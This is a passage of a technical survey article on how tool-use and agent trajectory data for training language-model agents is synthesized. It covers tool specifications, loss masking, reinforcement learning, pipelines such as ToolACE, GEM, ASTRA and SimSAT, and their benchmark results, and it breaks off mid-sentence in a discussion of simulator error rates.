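# Large-scale synthesis of tool-use and agent trajectory data

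## What a tool-use trajectory is and why it is manufactured

A large language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot cancel an order, for example, unless developers connect it to software that can. A tool is software that a model can call while it works, such as a search engine, a calculator, or a shop's cancellation function. An agent is a model that uses tools over several steps to finish a task. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on one task, consisting of the instructions, the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, the results the tools returned, and the final answer.

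Developers turn general language models into agents partly by training them on trajectories, often tens or hundreds of thousands. Few of these trajectories record a real customer's problem. In most published collections, language models wrote the requests and acted as the agent, and in some they also made up the tools and their outputs.

### How a model calls a tool

The model only writes text, and a program around it runs the tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The model starts with a tool specification for each available tool, a machine-readable entry that gives the tool's name, purpose, arguments and form of output. To use a tool, the model writes a call, a short piece of text in an agreed format with the tool's name and argument values. The harness picks out the call, runs the tool and appends the result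 to the text, and the model continues from there. In *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early system, generation stopped when the model produced an arrow symbol and resumed once a program had fetched the result and inserted it. Later systems put tags around the parts. *WebDancer* (2025), for instance, encloses thoughts, calls and results each in their own pair of tags. Many tools now reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs called MCP servers expose tools to language models.

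In an invented example, an online shop gives its agent three tools, `find_customer`, `list_orders` and `cancel_order`, and one rule: cancel an order only if it has not shipped. According to its specification, `cancel_order` takes an `order_id`, cancels that order, and returns the new status and the refund. A customer, Mara, has two open orders. She writes: "Please cancel the headphones and leave my other order alone. My email is mara@example.com." The agent makes three calls.

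| Step | Agent's reasoning | Agent's tool call | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need her customer number. | `find_customer(email="mara@example.com")` | `{"customer_id": "C-118"}` |
| 2 | Now her open orders. | `list_orders(customer_id="C-118", status="open")` | `[{"order_id": "O-5521", "item": "desk lamp", "shipped": false}, {"order_id": "O-5534", "item": "headphones", "shipped": false}]` |
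| 3 | The headphones have not shipped, so the rule allows it. | `cancel_order(order_id="O-5534")` | `{"status": "cancelled", "refund_eur": 85}` |

It then answers: "I have cancelled the headphones, and 85 euros will go back to your card. Your desk lamp order is unchanged."

Behind the tools lies a state, the stored facts that calls can change, which here means the shop's table of orders. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, give the general form. A user task $q$ arrives while the environment is in state $s_0$. At step $t$ the agent issues a call $a_t$; the environment executes it, moves from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, and returns an observation $o_t$, the tool result. After $H$ calls the agent writes its final response $y$, so the trajectory is

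$$\tau = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_H, o_H, y).$$

In Mara's example, $H = 3$, and the state does not change until the third call. The definition also requires software that can restore $s_0$, so that another attempt can start from the same two open orders.

### How a student learns from the record

A teacher model produces trajectories, and a student model trains on them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student learns to reproduce the recorded text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it reads the preceding tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the recorded token, so the loss is near zero when that probability is near one, and 0.69 when it is one half. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the average loss.

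With agent trajectories, developers normally average only over the tokens that the agent wrote. In the notation of Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, the standard loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the trajectory, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions that the agent wrote, and $p_\theta$ is the student's probability. The tool results remain in the context $y_{<i}$, but predicting them earns nothing, and practitioners call this masking. The order number O-5534 shows what it does. The number occurs twice in Mara's trajectory. In the second tool result it does not count. In the third call it does, and the student can only predict it by going back to the list and matching the number to the headphones. That is most of what the example has to teach.

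*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, explains why the mask is needed. A student trained to predict tool results learns to make them up. For example, it writes a plausible order list instead of calling `list_orders`. The loss still falls smoothly, so the problem doesn't show in the training curves.

*ACC* (2026) points out a drawback of masking. The masked loss splits into one term per turn, and each term rewards only the next local step, so the student gets little practice in combining evidence scattered over many turns. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with and without the mask on 50,000 trajectories of work in a computer terminal, where tool results made up about 45% of the tokens. The scores were close after SFT but diverged after a further round of reinforcement learning. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench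 2.0, the unmasked 4B model succeeded in 7.2% of single attempts, against 5.6% for the masked one. At 8B, the masked model did better on single attempts (12.3% against 11.0%), but the unmasked one solved more tasks at least once in sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%). With scores this low and so few tasks, the results raise doubts about masking but are not strong enough to justify dropping it. They also may not apply to tool results made up by a language model, because a student that learned to predict those would be learning another model's guesses.

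Reinforcement learning (RL) does not use recorded answers. The student makes its own attempts in an environment and receives a reward at the end of each one, based on how it went. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, one of the common methods. In GRPO, the student attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at Mara's request cancel the right order and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

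SFT therefore needs only a file of trajectories, while RL needs a working shop that can be reset to the same two open orders sixteen times, and a way to tell success from failure. Li and colleagues stress that the file's difficulty stays fixed even as the student learns. Developers often use both methods, with SFT as a cold start before RL, as in *WebDancer*. Some also add trajectories earlier, during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected data such as long documents, code and agent trajectories. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 20.3 billion tokens for this purpose, 9% of them from trajectories built directly on tools.

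### Why developers cannot simply collect trajectories

Language models learned to write from text that people had already written, but the web has few comparable records of tool use. Jiang and colleagues note that manuals, code repositories and interface documentation describe tools and workflows without showing anyone using them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, sampled roughly 250,000 segments from a web corpus and found that about 14% described an explicit multi-step procedure. A help page that explains how to cancel an order would be one example, but it has no customer number, no list with two orders in it and no result to react to. Someone has to supply these before the page can teach a student anything about step 3.

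People could write the missing parts, but that is expensive. *API-Bank* (2023), an early benchmark, reports a cost of 8 dollars for each dialogue that annotators wrote by hand and 10 cents for each one that a chain of five model-driven agents generated. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the hand-written dialogues were for testing, where mistakes matter more, and because the last agent in the chain, an automatic checker, discarded 35% of the generated items. Even so, the gap is wide. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) also points out that an annotator must understand each tool well enough to imagine what somebody would want from it, which is impractical across hundreds of tools from unrelated fields.

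The other source would be live services, but every practice run of `cancel_order` in a real shop cancels a customer's order. Li and colleagues list cost, safety and privacy among the obstacles, and add that a real environment is not repeatable, so a second attempt does not start from the same state as the first. *AgentBrew* (2026) observes that real applications also lack training tasks and a way to check them. A company may have logs of everything its agent did without knowing which episodes went well. *AgentBrew* is an attempt to learn from such raw logs.

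### The first pipelines

Schick and colleagues tried to get tool use out of ordinary text anyway. Their model, Toolformer, inserted candidate calls into web documents, a program executed them, and a filter kept those whose results lowered the loss on the words that followed by at least a set threshold. For example, a calculator call that returns 0.29 just before the words "29% passed the test" would be likely to pass. The method needed only a handful of human-written examples per tool, but more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls. Because the model generated each call independently, the data contained no chains of calls, so Toolformer could not have learned to carry Mara's customer number from the first call into the second.

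In mid-2023, two projects generated whole tool-use episodes instead of looking for tool use in text. For ToolAlpaca, Tang and colleagues took 500 entries from a public list of web interfaces (APIs) and had ChatGPT expand each short description into full documentation. Language models then played the user, the assistant, and a tool executor that made up the results, so none of the APIs had to work. After filtering, the dataset contained 3,938 episodes with more than 400 tools.

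Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) used real API calls in *ToolLLM*. They gathered 53,190 APIs from an online marketplace, kept the 16,464 that seemed reliable, and had ChatGPT write nearly 200,000 requests for them. ChatGPT then looked for a solution to each request by depth-first search, so it could back up and try another line of calls when one led nowhere. The search made 469,585 real calls and solved 126,486 requests, a yield (the share of generated items that survive the filters) of about 64%. The services had become less reliable by the following year, when *StableToolBench* (2024) scanned the same collection and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

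*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces later work through APIGen and ToolACE, two 2024 projects that kept only examples that passed checks of format, execution and meaning, to collections such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic, which has hundreds of thousands of trajectories. Some projects no longer aim mainly for size. The *Davinci-Tool* corpus of Yuan and colleagues has 30,395 trajectories, a quarter of what ToolLLM offered, but each passed an executable check of its outcome.

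### The pipeline as a chain

A pipeline that manufactured Mara's trajectory would start with the tools, in this case a shop's three functions. Developers collect specifications of real tools or have a model invent them. Next, a model writes the task, which describes a customer, her two orders, and what she wants done. Either a tool simulator or an executable environment answers the agent's calls. A tool simulator is a language model that invents responses without running any code. In an executable environment, the tools are working code, usually over a database, so a call changes the environment's state. The teacher plays the agent, and a user simulator, also a language model, plays Mara and replies if the agent asks her something.

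The last step is to filter the trajectories. Simple rules can catch a call to a tool that does not exist or an argument of the wrong type. A verifier is code that checks the final state or answer to decide whether the task was done. For Mara's task, it would check that O-5534 is cancelled and O-5521 is still open. When code can't decide this, another language model, called a judge, grades the trajectory, often using a written list of success criteria called a rubric. Many pipelines have the teacher attempt each task several times and keep only the attempts that pass, which is called rejection sampling.

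Not every pipeline has all these parts. Xu and colleagues have one model write the entire episode in a single pass, including the customer's messages and the tool results. In every variant, a fault in one part carries over to the next. For example, no teacher can complete a task that mentions a kettle missing from the database. If the verifier checks only the headphones, it accepts a trajectory in which the agent cancels both orders, and the student learns from that trajectory.

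### The benchmarks

Developers evaluate the data by training a student model on it and giving the student tasks it has not seen. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in the arguments correctly. Its third version includes multi-turn tasks in a Python environment, with 200 in each of four categories: ordinary tasks, tasks with a missing parameter, tasks with a missing function, and tasks with a long context. ACEBench has similar tests and also includes incomplete or faulty requests and multi-turn tasks in a simulated environment.

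τ-bench is closer to Mara's case. The agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop under a written policy, and the test compares the database at the end with the state it should be in. Its tools are artificial; *LiveMCPBench* (2025) explains this choice, common among such benchmarks, by the instability of real interfaces. The successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too and the agent must talk her through using them.

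AppWorld simulates everyday applications, such as email, shopping and payments. The agent writes code that calls them, and tests check the final state to confirm that it completed the task without collateral damage. OfficeBench gives the agent office tasks that span documents, spreadsheets, email and a calendar. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests, screened by human reviewers, from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and the project's own tests check whether the fix works.

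## Generating the tools and the tasks

A pipeline needs tools first, because a task can only require what the tools can do. Developers collect real tool specifications, have a model invent new ones, or derive them from ordinary text. They then need tasks, but turning a list of functions into a believable request is hard.

### Collecting real specifications

The most direct way to obtain tools is to collect existing ones, as Qin and colleagues did for ToolLLM. For *ASTRA* (2026), researchers at the Chinese company Beike collected tool documents from MCP registries, API marketplaces, their own company and public datasets. They converted the documents to one format and grouped the tools by the service they came from. They then dropped groups with fewer than three tools, which would rarely support a multi-step task, and tools whose descriptions were too vague to act on. That left 19,036 tools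 in 1,585 groups, about twelve per group. *ASTRA* calls every group an MCP server, but some exist only as documents, so a simulator has to generate their tools' responses.

A collection of real tools covers only what people have published. TOUCAN and Firefly start from real tools, while Kimi K2's developers mixed real tools with invented ones.

### ToolACE

In *ToolACE*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) wanted a wider range of APIs than was publicly available. They started with software-related documents from a pretraining corpus, such as manuals, API documentation and tutorials. From each document, a strong language model extracted a domain, such as entertainment, and the functions that an API in that domain might offer. It then repeatedly split those functions into narrower ones to form a tree of possible functions.

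To make one API, the pipeline samples a part of this tree. A small part gives an API with one simple purpose, and a large part gives a detailed, specialized one. A model receives the sampled functions and an existing API as an example, and writes a new definition. It is also instructed to introduce variation by adding a parameter or a constraint, changing a parameter's type, or altering what the API returns. For example, a hotel API that cancels one booking might become a `cancel_order` API in the shopping branch that takes a list of order numbers and requires a reason for each. After many rounds, and with some real APIs included, the pool held 26,507 APIs in 390 domains, compared with 16,464 in 49 domains for ToolLLM. The API counts are the safer comparison because each project defines domains differently.

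Three language models then act out a dialogue about one or more sampled APIs. One plays the user, one plays the assistant, and one plays the tools and makes up their results. The assistant model generates each action several times, and the pipeline uses an action only if the attempts agree. Some dialogues contain a single call, several independent calls, or calls that depend on earlier results, as in Mara's case. In others the assistant should not call anything, because no tool fits or the user left out a required value.

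Liu and colleagues also matched the difficulty of the dialogues to the student. They measured an example's difficulty by the student's training loss on it, which is higher when the student assigns a lower probability to the recorded response. Examples that the student already answers correctly set the lower end of the useful range, and examples whose loss stays high even after fine-tuning set the upper end. If a dialogue is too easy, the user model is instructed to ask for something that needs more APIs, or to word the request less like the API's description. If it is too hard, the user model is instructed to simplify. The loss tends to rise with the number of APIs on offer, the number used, and how much the wording of the request differs from the specification. For example, "Cancel the headphones" is further from the text of `cancel_order` than "cancel order O-5534" is.

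The evidence that this fitting helps is modest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model did slightly better on BFCL after training on the middle 60,000 examples by difficulty than on the easiest or hardest 60,000. Its score fell from 59.22% to 57.61% when a different model of similar size gauged the difficulty.

Verification has two layers. The first uses fixed rules to check that the API definition is valid, that the call names a listed tool, that all required parameters are present and correctly formatted, and that each tool result follows its call. The second uses several language models, because Liu and colleagues found that asking one model whether a whole example was correct worked badly. One model checks for argument values that appear in neither the user's request nor the system prompt. Taken literally, that test would reject Mara's third call, whose order number comes from a tool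 result, so the checker presumably accepts values from tool results too. Another model checks that the responses complete the task and follow the instructions, and a third compares the made-up tool results with the API definition. Human experts oversaw the process. Neither layer executes the calls, so a call that matches its specification passes regardless of what a real tool would have done. Still, BFCL scores rose with each layer, even though each left less training data.

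In September 2024, the 8B student came third on BFCL with 59.22%, just behind GPT-4-turbo (59.49%) and GPT-4o (59.29%). It scored about 90% on the standard single-turn calls but only 14.37% on multi-turn tasks, where GPT-4o-mini scored 25.75%. Liu and colleagues also trained the same base model on 25,000 examples from each of three datasets, and on a version of their own data without what they call multi-type examples, which include dialogues where no tool fits.

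| Training data (25,000 examples) | BFCL overall | Multi-turn | Makes no call when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM | 24.90% | 0.00% | 4.41% |
| APIGen | 40.51% | 4.38% | 11.87% |
| ToolACE | 58.19% | 16.50% | 86.42% |
| ToolACE without multi-type examples | 42.71% | 1.75% | 6.99% |

Without the examples that teach the student when not to call a tool, ToolACE scores about the same as APIGen. Most of its lead on this benchmark therefore comes from those examples, and much less from the size of its API pool. The benchmark also contains almost no tasks with dependent calls, so leaving dialogues with such calls out of the training data lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

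That gap showed later, when Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, fine-tuned seven Qwen models on ToolACE data and tested them on AppWorld, where tasks need long chains of dependent calls. On the normal test split, three models scored lower than before fine-tuning, and the largest gain was 2 points. They were comparing ToolACE with their own dataset, but the result fits what ToolACE contains.

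Lee and colleagues invented tools in a much simpler way. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro twelve domain names and one example entry. The model proposed 65 applications and wrote specifications for 1,062 APIs. They then used fixed rules to check that each API had well-defined parameters and a response format. This cost 9 cents per application, less than 6 dollars in all. The pool is one twenty-fifth the size of ToolACE's, but the APIs within each application create, read, update and delete the same records, so a task can change a record with one API and read it back with another.

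### From documents to training data

ToolACE used documents only to find out which tools might exist. *AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) turned documents into the training examples themselves. Synthetic data projects had often started from existing prompts, which limits the data to variations on them. AgentInstruct needs only raw text and code files as seeds. Microsoft's post about the project, *Orca-AgentInstruct*, calls the aim "generative teaching", which means producing plenty of varied and difficult data to teach a model a chosen skill.

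Groups of model-driven agents generate the data in stages. The first group transforms the content of a seed into a form that suits the target skill, and the next writes instructions from it. Pairs of agents then refine each instruction, with one suggesting a change and the other editing the text, and a model writes the response. For tool use, a code file from an online shop might become a list of callable functions. An agent could then write a customer's request to cancel an order for headphones, and the refinement could add a second order that the customer wants to keep.

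AgentInstruct produced 25 million pairs of prompts and responses, and Microsoft released one million of them. The pairs cover tool use along with text editing, creative writing, coding, reading comprehension and other skills, so the total doesn't show how much of the data is for tool use. The headline results come from benchmarks that don't involve calling tools. Mistral-7B trained on the data did 40% better than Mistral's own instruction-tuned version on AGIEval, a set of exam questions, and 54% better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Later tool-use pipelines could borrow AgentInstruct's method of starting from raw text and making the result harder in a separate step.

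GEM, the pipeline of Xu and colleagues, applies a similar method to whole trajectories. The first of its four stages selects text segments that describe a multi-step procedure. In the second, a model extracts the procedure, designs a function for each step, and records which steps come before which. The model is also prompted to look for rules implied by the text, such as that a name must be unique or that only some users may take an action. A help page about cancelling orders could yield Mara's three tools and the rule about shipped goods.

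In the third stage, the model GLM-4.6 writes the complete episode. The rules from the source text become the agent's instructions, and the prompt calls for user requests that are incomplete or break a rule, so that the agent has to ask a question or refuse. One episode comes from a text about photo editing that allows font sizes between 8 and 96 points. The user asks for a larger size, and the agent refuses and offers a permitted one. Later, the agent switches to another printer when the first fails. The fourth stage rewrites the episode with more tools, vaguer requests, more realistic tool results and longer chains of calls. Rule-based checks then cover the format, and a judge looks for argument values that have no source in the dialogue.

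A finished trajectory has 16.3 tool calls on average, compared with 4.3 in APIGen-MT, a multi-turn successor to APIGen. Training on 10,000 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B from 28.35% to 44.88% on the multi-turn part of BFCL, above GPT-4.1 at 38.88%. Without the fourth stage, which makes the episodes harder, the same model reached only 32.50%. That stage therefore accounted for three quarters of the 32B model's gain, but only about a third of the gain for Qwen3-8B, which rose from 18.00% to 30.25%. At the larger size, most of the benefit came from what the generating model added to the text, although Xu and colleagues present the text as a source of authentic human experience.

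Qwen3-8B can also be trained to turn a text directly into a trajectory, without the separate stages. An 8B student trained on its output scored 28.38%, close to the 30.25% reached with data from the full pipeline, and the data cost much less to generate.

Xu and colleagues describe their data as out-of-domain for τ²-bench, which tests airline and retail service. This is not entirely convincing, because the example in their third-stage prompt is a retail agent that may cancel only pending orders. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the 8B student scored 44.52%, slightly above students trained on two datasets made for the benchmark's domains (42.54% and 43.20%). On airline tasks it scored 22.00%, below both (23.50% and 35.50%). This is consistent with some help from the prompt, but the retail margins are too small to settle it.

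### Choosing tools that belong together

The easiest way to get a task from a list of tools is to draw a few at random and ask a model for a request that needs them all. If the tools are unrelated, the request is rarely one a person would make. A good multi-step task needs tools that can use each other's results.

For *ASTRA*, a model looked at each server and proposed tasks, along with sequences of tools that might solve them. The researchers merged each server's sequences into a directed graph, where each tool is a node and an arrow leads from one tool to another if the second directly follows the first in any sequence. New sequences come from random walks of limited length along the arrows, weighted to make some arrows more likely than others.

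Suppose that the model has proposed two sequences for Mara's shop:

- `find_customer` → `list_orders` → `cancel_order`
- `list_orders` → `track_parcel` → `report_loss`

Both proposals contain `list_orders`, so a walk can switch from one to the other at that tool and produce the chain `find_customer` → `list_orders` → `track_parcel` → `report_loss`. Neither proposal contained this chain, and it makes a sensible task about a missing parcel.

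An arrow means only that a model once put two tools next to each other, so some walks make no sense. A walk that starts at `track_parcel`, for instance, has no parcel number unless the task supplies one. The pipeline checks that every required argument could come from the task or from an earlier result, and that the task is coherent. Walks stay within one server, so if the shop and the calendar had separate servers, the pipeline could not generate a task that cancels an order in the shop and then removes the delivery from Mara's calendar.

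A model then writes tasks that the valid chains would solve. It also writes some from the server's specifications alone, which gives a wider range of subjects but less assurance that the tools can solve the task. Further rewrites change the wording, add requirements, or imitate a type of user, such as a novice or someone who writes tersely. Each candidate is scored on clarity, realism, and whether it needs tools, and must reach a threshold on all three. The third threshold removes questions that a model could answer from memory.

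*ToolWeave* (2026) emphasizes structure even more. Its pipeline enforces multi-step interactions and tracks where each argument value comes from. With this structure, open-weight models produced better training data than pipelines using frontier models, and the paper concludes that structure matters more than the size of the generating model. GEM's small synthesizer provides some support for this conclusion, but it was trained on the output of a much larger model.

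### A grid of task types

A tool graph helps to make a task coherent. It does not control how many easy tasks there are, or how many only read data. Lee and colleagues decide this in advance with a grid. Every task has one of three difficulty levels and one of three action types (mostly reading, mostly writing, or both). It also has one of four focuses: meeting several constraints at once, deriving a value such as a total and acting on it, repeating an operation for every item in a set, or no particular focus. Finally, there are ten combinations of how many applications the task involves and how many APIs it uses in each. This makes

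$$3 \times 3 \times 4 \times 10 = 360$$

cells, and the pipeline asks for 100 candidate tasks in each. The prompt describes what the cell requires. A medium task, for example, has to contain indirect references that the agent must look up, like "the headphones" in Mara's message.

A judge rejects about two thirds of the candidates. In the run that produced data in AppWorld's format, 10,509 of 32,009 passed. The remaining candidates no longer match the proportions of the grid.

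| Applications in the task | Share of grid cells | Share of accepted tasks | Share of final trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 57% | 74% |
| 2 | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% | 6% |

Lee and colleagues suggest that models struggle to compose meaningful tasks across applications, and that real tasks are also unevenly distributed. But half of the grid was already set aside for single-application tasks, and the biggest shift came later, when the teacher attempted the tasks and a judge filtered the results. A developer who wants 20% of the final data to span three applications would have to request far more than 20%.

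### Sampling rare tools more often

A generator can also overuse a few familiar tools. Lee and colleagues counter this with inverse-frequency sampling. They count how many tasks have used each application so far, and choose application $a$ with probability

$$p(a) \propto \frac{1}{1 + c(a)},$$

where $c(a)$ is its count. The 1 in the denominator prevents a division by zero for applications that no task has used yet.

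For example, four invented applications with counts of 99, 49, 19 and 4 have weights of 1/100, 1/50, 1/20 and 1/5, which add up to 0.28. Dividing each weight by 0.28 gives the probabilities. The pipeline updates the counts at the start of each cell, so all 100 tasks in a cell use the same probabilities. The last two columns show the expected counts and new probabilities after one cell of single-application tasks.

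| Application | Count | Weight | Probability | Expected new tasks | New count | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 99 | 0.01 | 3.6% | 4 | 103 | 14.4% |
| Calendar | 49 | 0.02 | 7.1% | 7 | 56 | 26.3% |
| Bank | 19 | 0.05 | 17.9% | 18 | 37 | 39.5% |
| Notes | 4 | 0.20 | 71.4% | 71 | 75 | 19.7% |

The notes application starts with a 71.4% chance of being chosen, compared with 25% under uniform sampling. One cell later, its count is higher than those of the calendar and the bank, and the bank becomes the most likely choice. The counts therefore even out quickly, with some overshooting. In practice they change less smoothly than these averages, because each call to the generator returns ten tasks for the same selection of applications.

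For the chosen applications, the generator sees all the API specifications and a list of the ten least-used APIs, which it is told to prefer. This list probably matters more than the formula, because uniform sampling would also even out the applications in the long run, whereas a language model choosing APIs could keep returning to the same few. Of the 1,062 APIs, 1,058 appear in at least one final trajectory and 996 in at least five. Lee and colleagues credit the sampling for this coverage, but they give no figures for the same pipeline without it.

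### Requests that read like procedures

A model that must write a task using a certain number of functions from a given list can comply most easily by describing the calls one after another. For Mara's shop, it might write: "Find my customer record using my email address, list my open orders, check which one contains headphones and whether it has shipped, and then cancel it using its order number." Lee and colleagues found that tasks generated from specifications often take this form, spelling out steps that any agent would work out for itself.

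A student trained on such tasks practices turning dictated steps into calls but gets little practice in planning, which a request like "please cancel the headphones" requires. Lee and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite every accepted task as a short request that states the goal. In one task of 402 characters, the agent was told to go through all expenses and payments outside any group, check the comments on each, and count the different people who had written them. The 85-character rewrite contains only the question of how many people have commented on those expenses and payments.

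The same task shows how the API quota can distort the data. Its list of five required APIs includes one that deletes comments, although the user only wants a number. The generator may have added it to reach five. The judge that accepted this API was GLM-4.7, the same model that wrote and rewrote the task.

Rewriting can also damage a task. If Mara's request loses her email address, the agent has nothing to pass to `find_customer`, and if it loses "leave my other order alone", it drops a condition she cared about. A shorter request also leaves more ways to solve the task, so the agent may never call the rare API that the task was meant to cover. The judge therefore checks every rewritten task again, and the pipeline restores the original wording of any that fail. Over both runs, the teacher received 25,729 tasks, of which 8,173, almost a third, were still in their original form.

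It is not known whether the rewriting improves the student. Lee and colleagues compared simulators, teachers and numbers of domains, but not original and rewritten tasks. ToolACE gives an indirect reason to expect a benefit. Requests worded less like the specification gave the student a higher loss, and up to a point the student learns more from such requests. Scores also rose after GEM's fourth stage made requests vaguer, but the same stage also added tools and lengthened the chains of calls.

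## Language models that simulate tool responses

Lee and colleagues invented APIs with no working code behind them. In their pipeline, SimSAT, when the teacher attempts a task, a language model generates the responses to its calls. These responses must be consistent with each other. If the teacher cancels Mara's headphone order, the next list of her open orders must leave it out, even though no database records the change.

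### How SimSAT answers a call

The simulator is GLM-5.1, the same model that plays the teacher. Its prompt for each call contains:

- the task that the agent is solving
- the name, email address and phone number of a fictitious user
- a date and time, fixed for the whole task
- the earlier calls to the same application, with their responses
- the full specification of the API
- the arguments of the call

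The earlier calls and responses are the only record of the state, and the pipeline deletes them when the task ends. Each call goes through up to five steps.

1. Ordinary code checks the arguments for unknown or missing parameters, wrong types and forbidden values. A faulty call gets an error message straight away, without involving the model, so the same mistake always produces the same error.
2. If the arguments are fine, the model writes a response in JSON, a standard text format for data, following six rules.
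3. Code checks that the response has either the format in the specification or the standard error format.
4. If the call only reads data, GLM-5.1 also acts as a judge. It receives everything the simulator received, plus the response, and returns a verdict, a list of problems and suggested corrections. Calls that change data skip this step, because their responses are usually simple confirmations and judging them would double the cost.
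5. If a response fails a check, the pipeline adds it to the prompt along with the reasons and asks the model to try again. Format errors and consistency errors have separate limits on the number of attempts. When either limit runs out, the pipeline abandons the trajectory.

The six rules cover most of what a real backend would do automatically. The examples in the last column apply them to Mara's shop.

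| Rule | What the response must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Fit the fictitious user's profile | `find_customer` returns Mara's own email address |
| Format | Follow the specification, or return an error if earlier calls make the request impossible | Cancelling an order that no longer exists gives an error |
| Lists | Return a number of items that fits the page size and the earlier calls | With 25 orders and 10 per page, the third page has 5 |
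| Consistency | Preserve earlier facts and changes, including counts and totals | The headphones stay cancelled |
| Realism | Use unique identifiers, plausible values and timestamps in the right order | No past order has tomorrow's date |
| Diversity | Mix items that matter to the task with others that do not | The list contains a desk lamp as well as the headphones |

The last rule counteracts a side effect of showing the task to the simulator. A simulator given the task of cancelling Mara's headphones could easily return an order list containing only the headphones, which would leave the agent nothing to choose between. The rules therefore set the share of relevant items at roughly 30–50%. Showing the simulator the task also helps it invent data that make the task solvable, whereas a real shop's records might contain no order for headphones.

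Fewer than 4% of simulated calls needed a retry. Even so, simulation failures ended 1,201 of the 10,509 attempts in AppWorld's format, where the agent writes Python code, and 723 of the 15,220 attempts in OfficeBench's format, where it makes one call at a time. Some of these failures were timeouts, because a single Python loop can send the simulator many calls.

### The food-delivery cart

In one SimSAT trajectory, the user asks the agent to remove every item over $20 from a food-delivery cart. The agent logs in and calls `show_cart`. No cart existed before this call, so the simulator generates one with a ribeye ($28.99), salmon ($24.50), two burgers ($14.99 each), a salad ($11.99) and pasta ($16.99). The agent removes the ribeye and the salmon in separate calls, then looks at the cart again.

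| Call | Subtotal | Fee | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `show_cart` | $112.45 | $3.99 | $9.56 | $126.00 |
| `remove_from_cart` (ribeye) | not given | not given | not given | $94.54 |
| `remove_from_cart` (salmon) | not given | not given | not given | $67.96 |
| `show_cart` | $58.96 | $3.99 | $5.01 | $67.96 |

Every total is correct to the cent. The tax is always 8.5% of the subtotal, although the rate doesn't appear in any of the responses. The second cart contains exactly the three remaining products.

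In this example, the judge does not check the totals after the two removals, because removals change data. If the simulator had wrongly returned $97.54 after the first removal, the pipeline would have accepted that figure and added it to the history. Later responses would then have been inconsistent with either the wrong total or the prices.

A second gap arises because the history covers only one application. Suppose the agent cancels Mara's headphone order in the shop and then checks her bank account for the refund. The simulator's prompt for the bank contains the task but not the shop's response, so the model would have to guess that the refund is 85 euros. About a quarter of SimSAT's trajectories involve more than one application.

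### Removing the history

To measure the value of the history, Lee and colleagues ran the pipeline again with a stateless simulator, which received only the specification and the arguments. They then trained the same seven Qwen models on the new trajectories and tested them on two parts each of AppWorld and OfficeBench. Training on the original simulator's trajectories gave better results in all 28 combinations of model and test. The table shows the range of the difference across the seven models and the scores for Qwen3-8B.

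| Test | Advantage of history, seven models (points) | Qwen3-8B before training | Trained without history | Trained with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 3.2–20.9 | 20.2% | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| AppWorld, challenge | 3.1–26.8 | 7.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| OfficeBench, two applications | 7.4–24.5 | 63.2% | 58.4% | 78.2% |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 5.3–12.7 | 32.7% | 42.1% | 48.4% |

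On AppWorld, Qwen3-8B got about nine tenths of its improvement from stateless trajectories, in which each tool response was generated without reference to the others. This was the highest share, but even Qwen3.5-9B got about two thirds of its gain on the normal tasks this way. Much of what these students learned apparently doesn't require a coherent state. Perhaps they learned how to log in, read a specification or page through a list. On OfficeBench's two-application tasks, however, training on the stateless data made Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B worse.

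Lee and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the history. Taken literally, though, their description means that the stateless simulator also lacked the task and the user's profile. It could then have filled the cart only with items costing $20 or less, and the comparison would measure the value of context in general.

### The audit of 26,716 responses

Lee and colleagues also sampled 1,000 successful trajectories and had a proprietary language model check each of the 26,716 simulated responses against the specification, the arguments and the earlier calls. The model classified 96.0% of the responses as valid.

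Many calls, such as a login or a first look at a cart, are easy to answer consistently because there is little earlier state to contradict. Lee and colleagues therefore picked out 469 reads whose correct response depends on an earlier write, like the second `show_cart` above. The auditing model accepted 88.7% of the responses to these reads.

Both figures come from one language model judging another's output, because no code could supply the correct response. The auditor can miss errors or flag valid responses. It also worked from the same history as the simulator, so it could not have detected that the shop's refund was missing from the bank. The sample contains only successful trajectories, so the figures don't cover responses in failed attempts.

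A 4% error rate adds up over a long trajectory. The sample averages 26.7 calls per trajectory, so the expected number of invalid responses in each is

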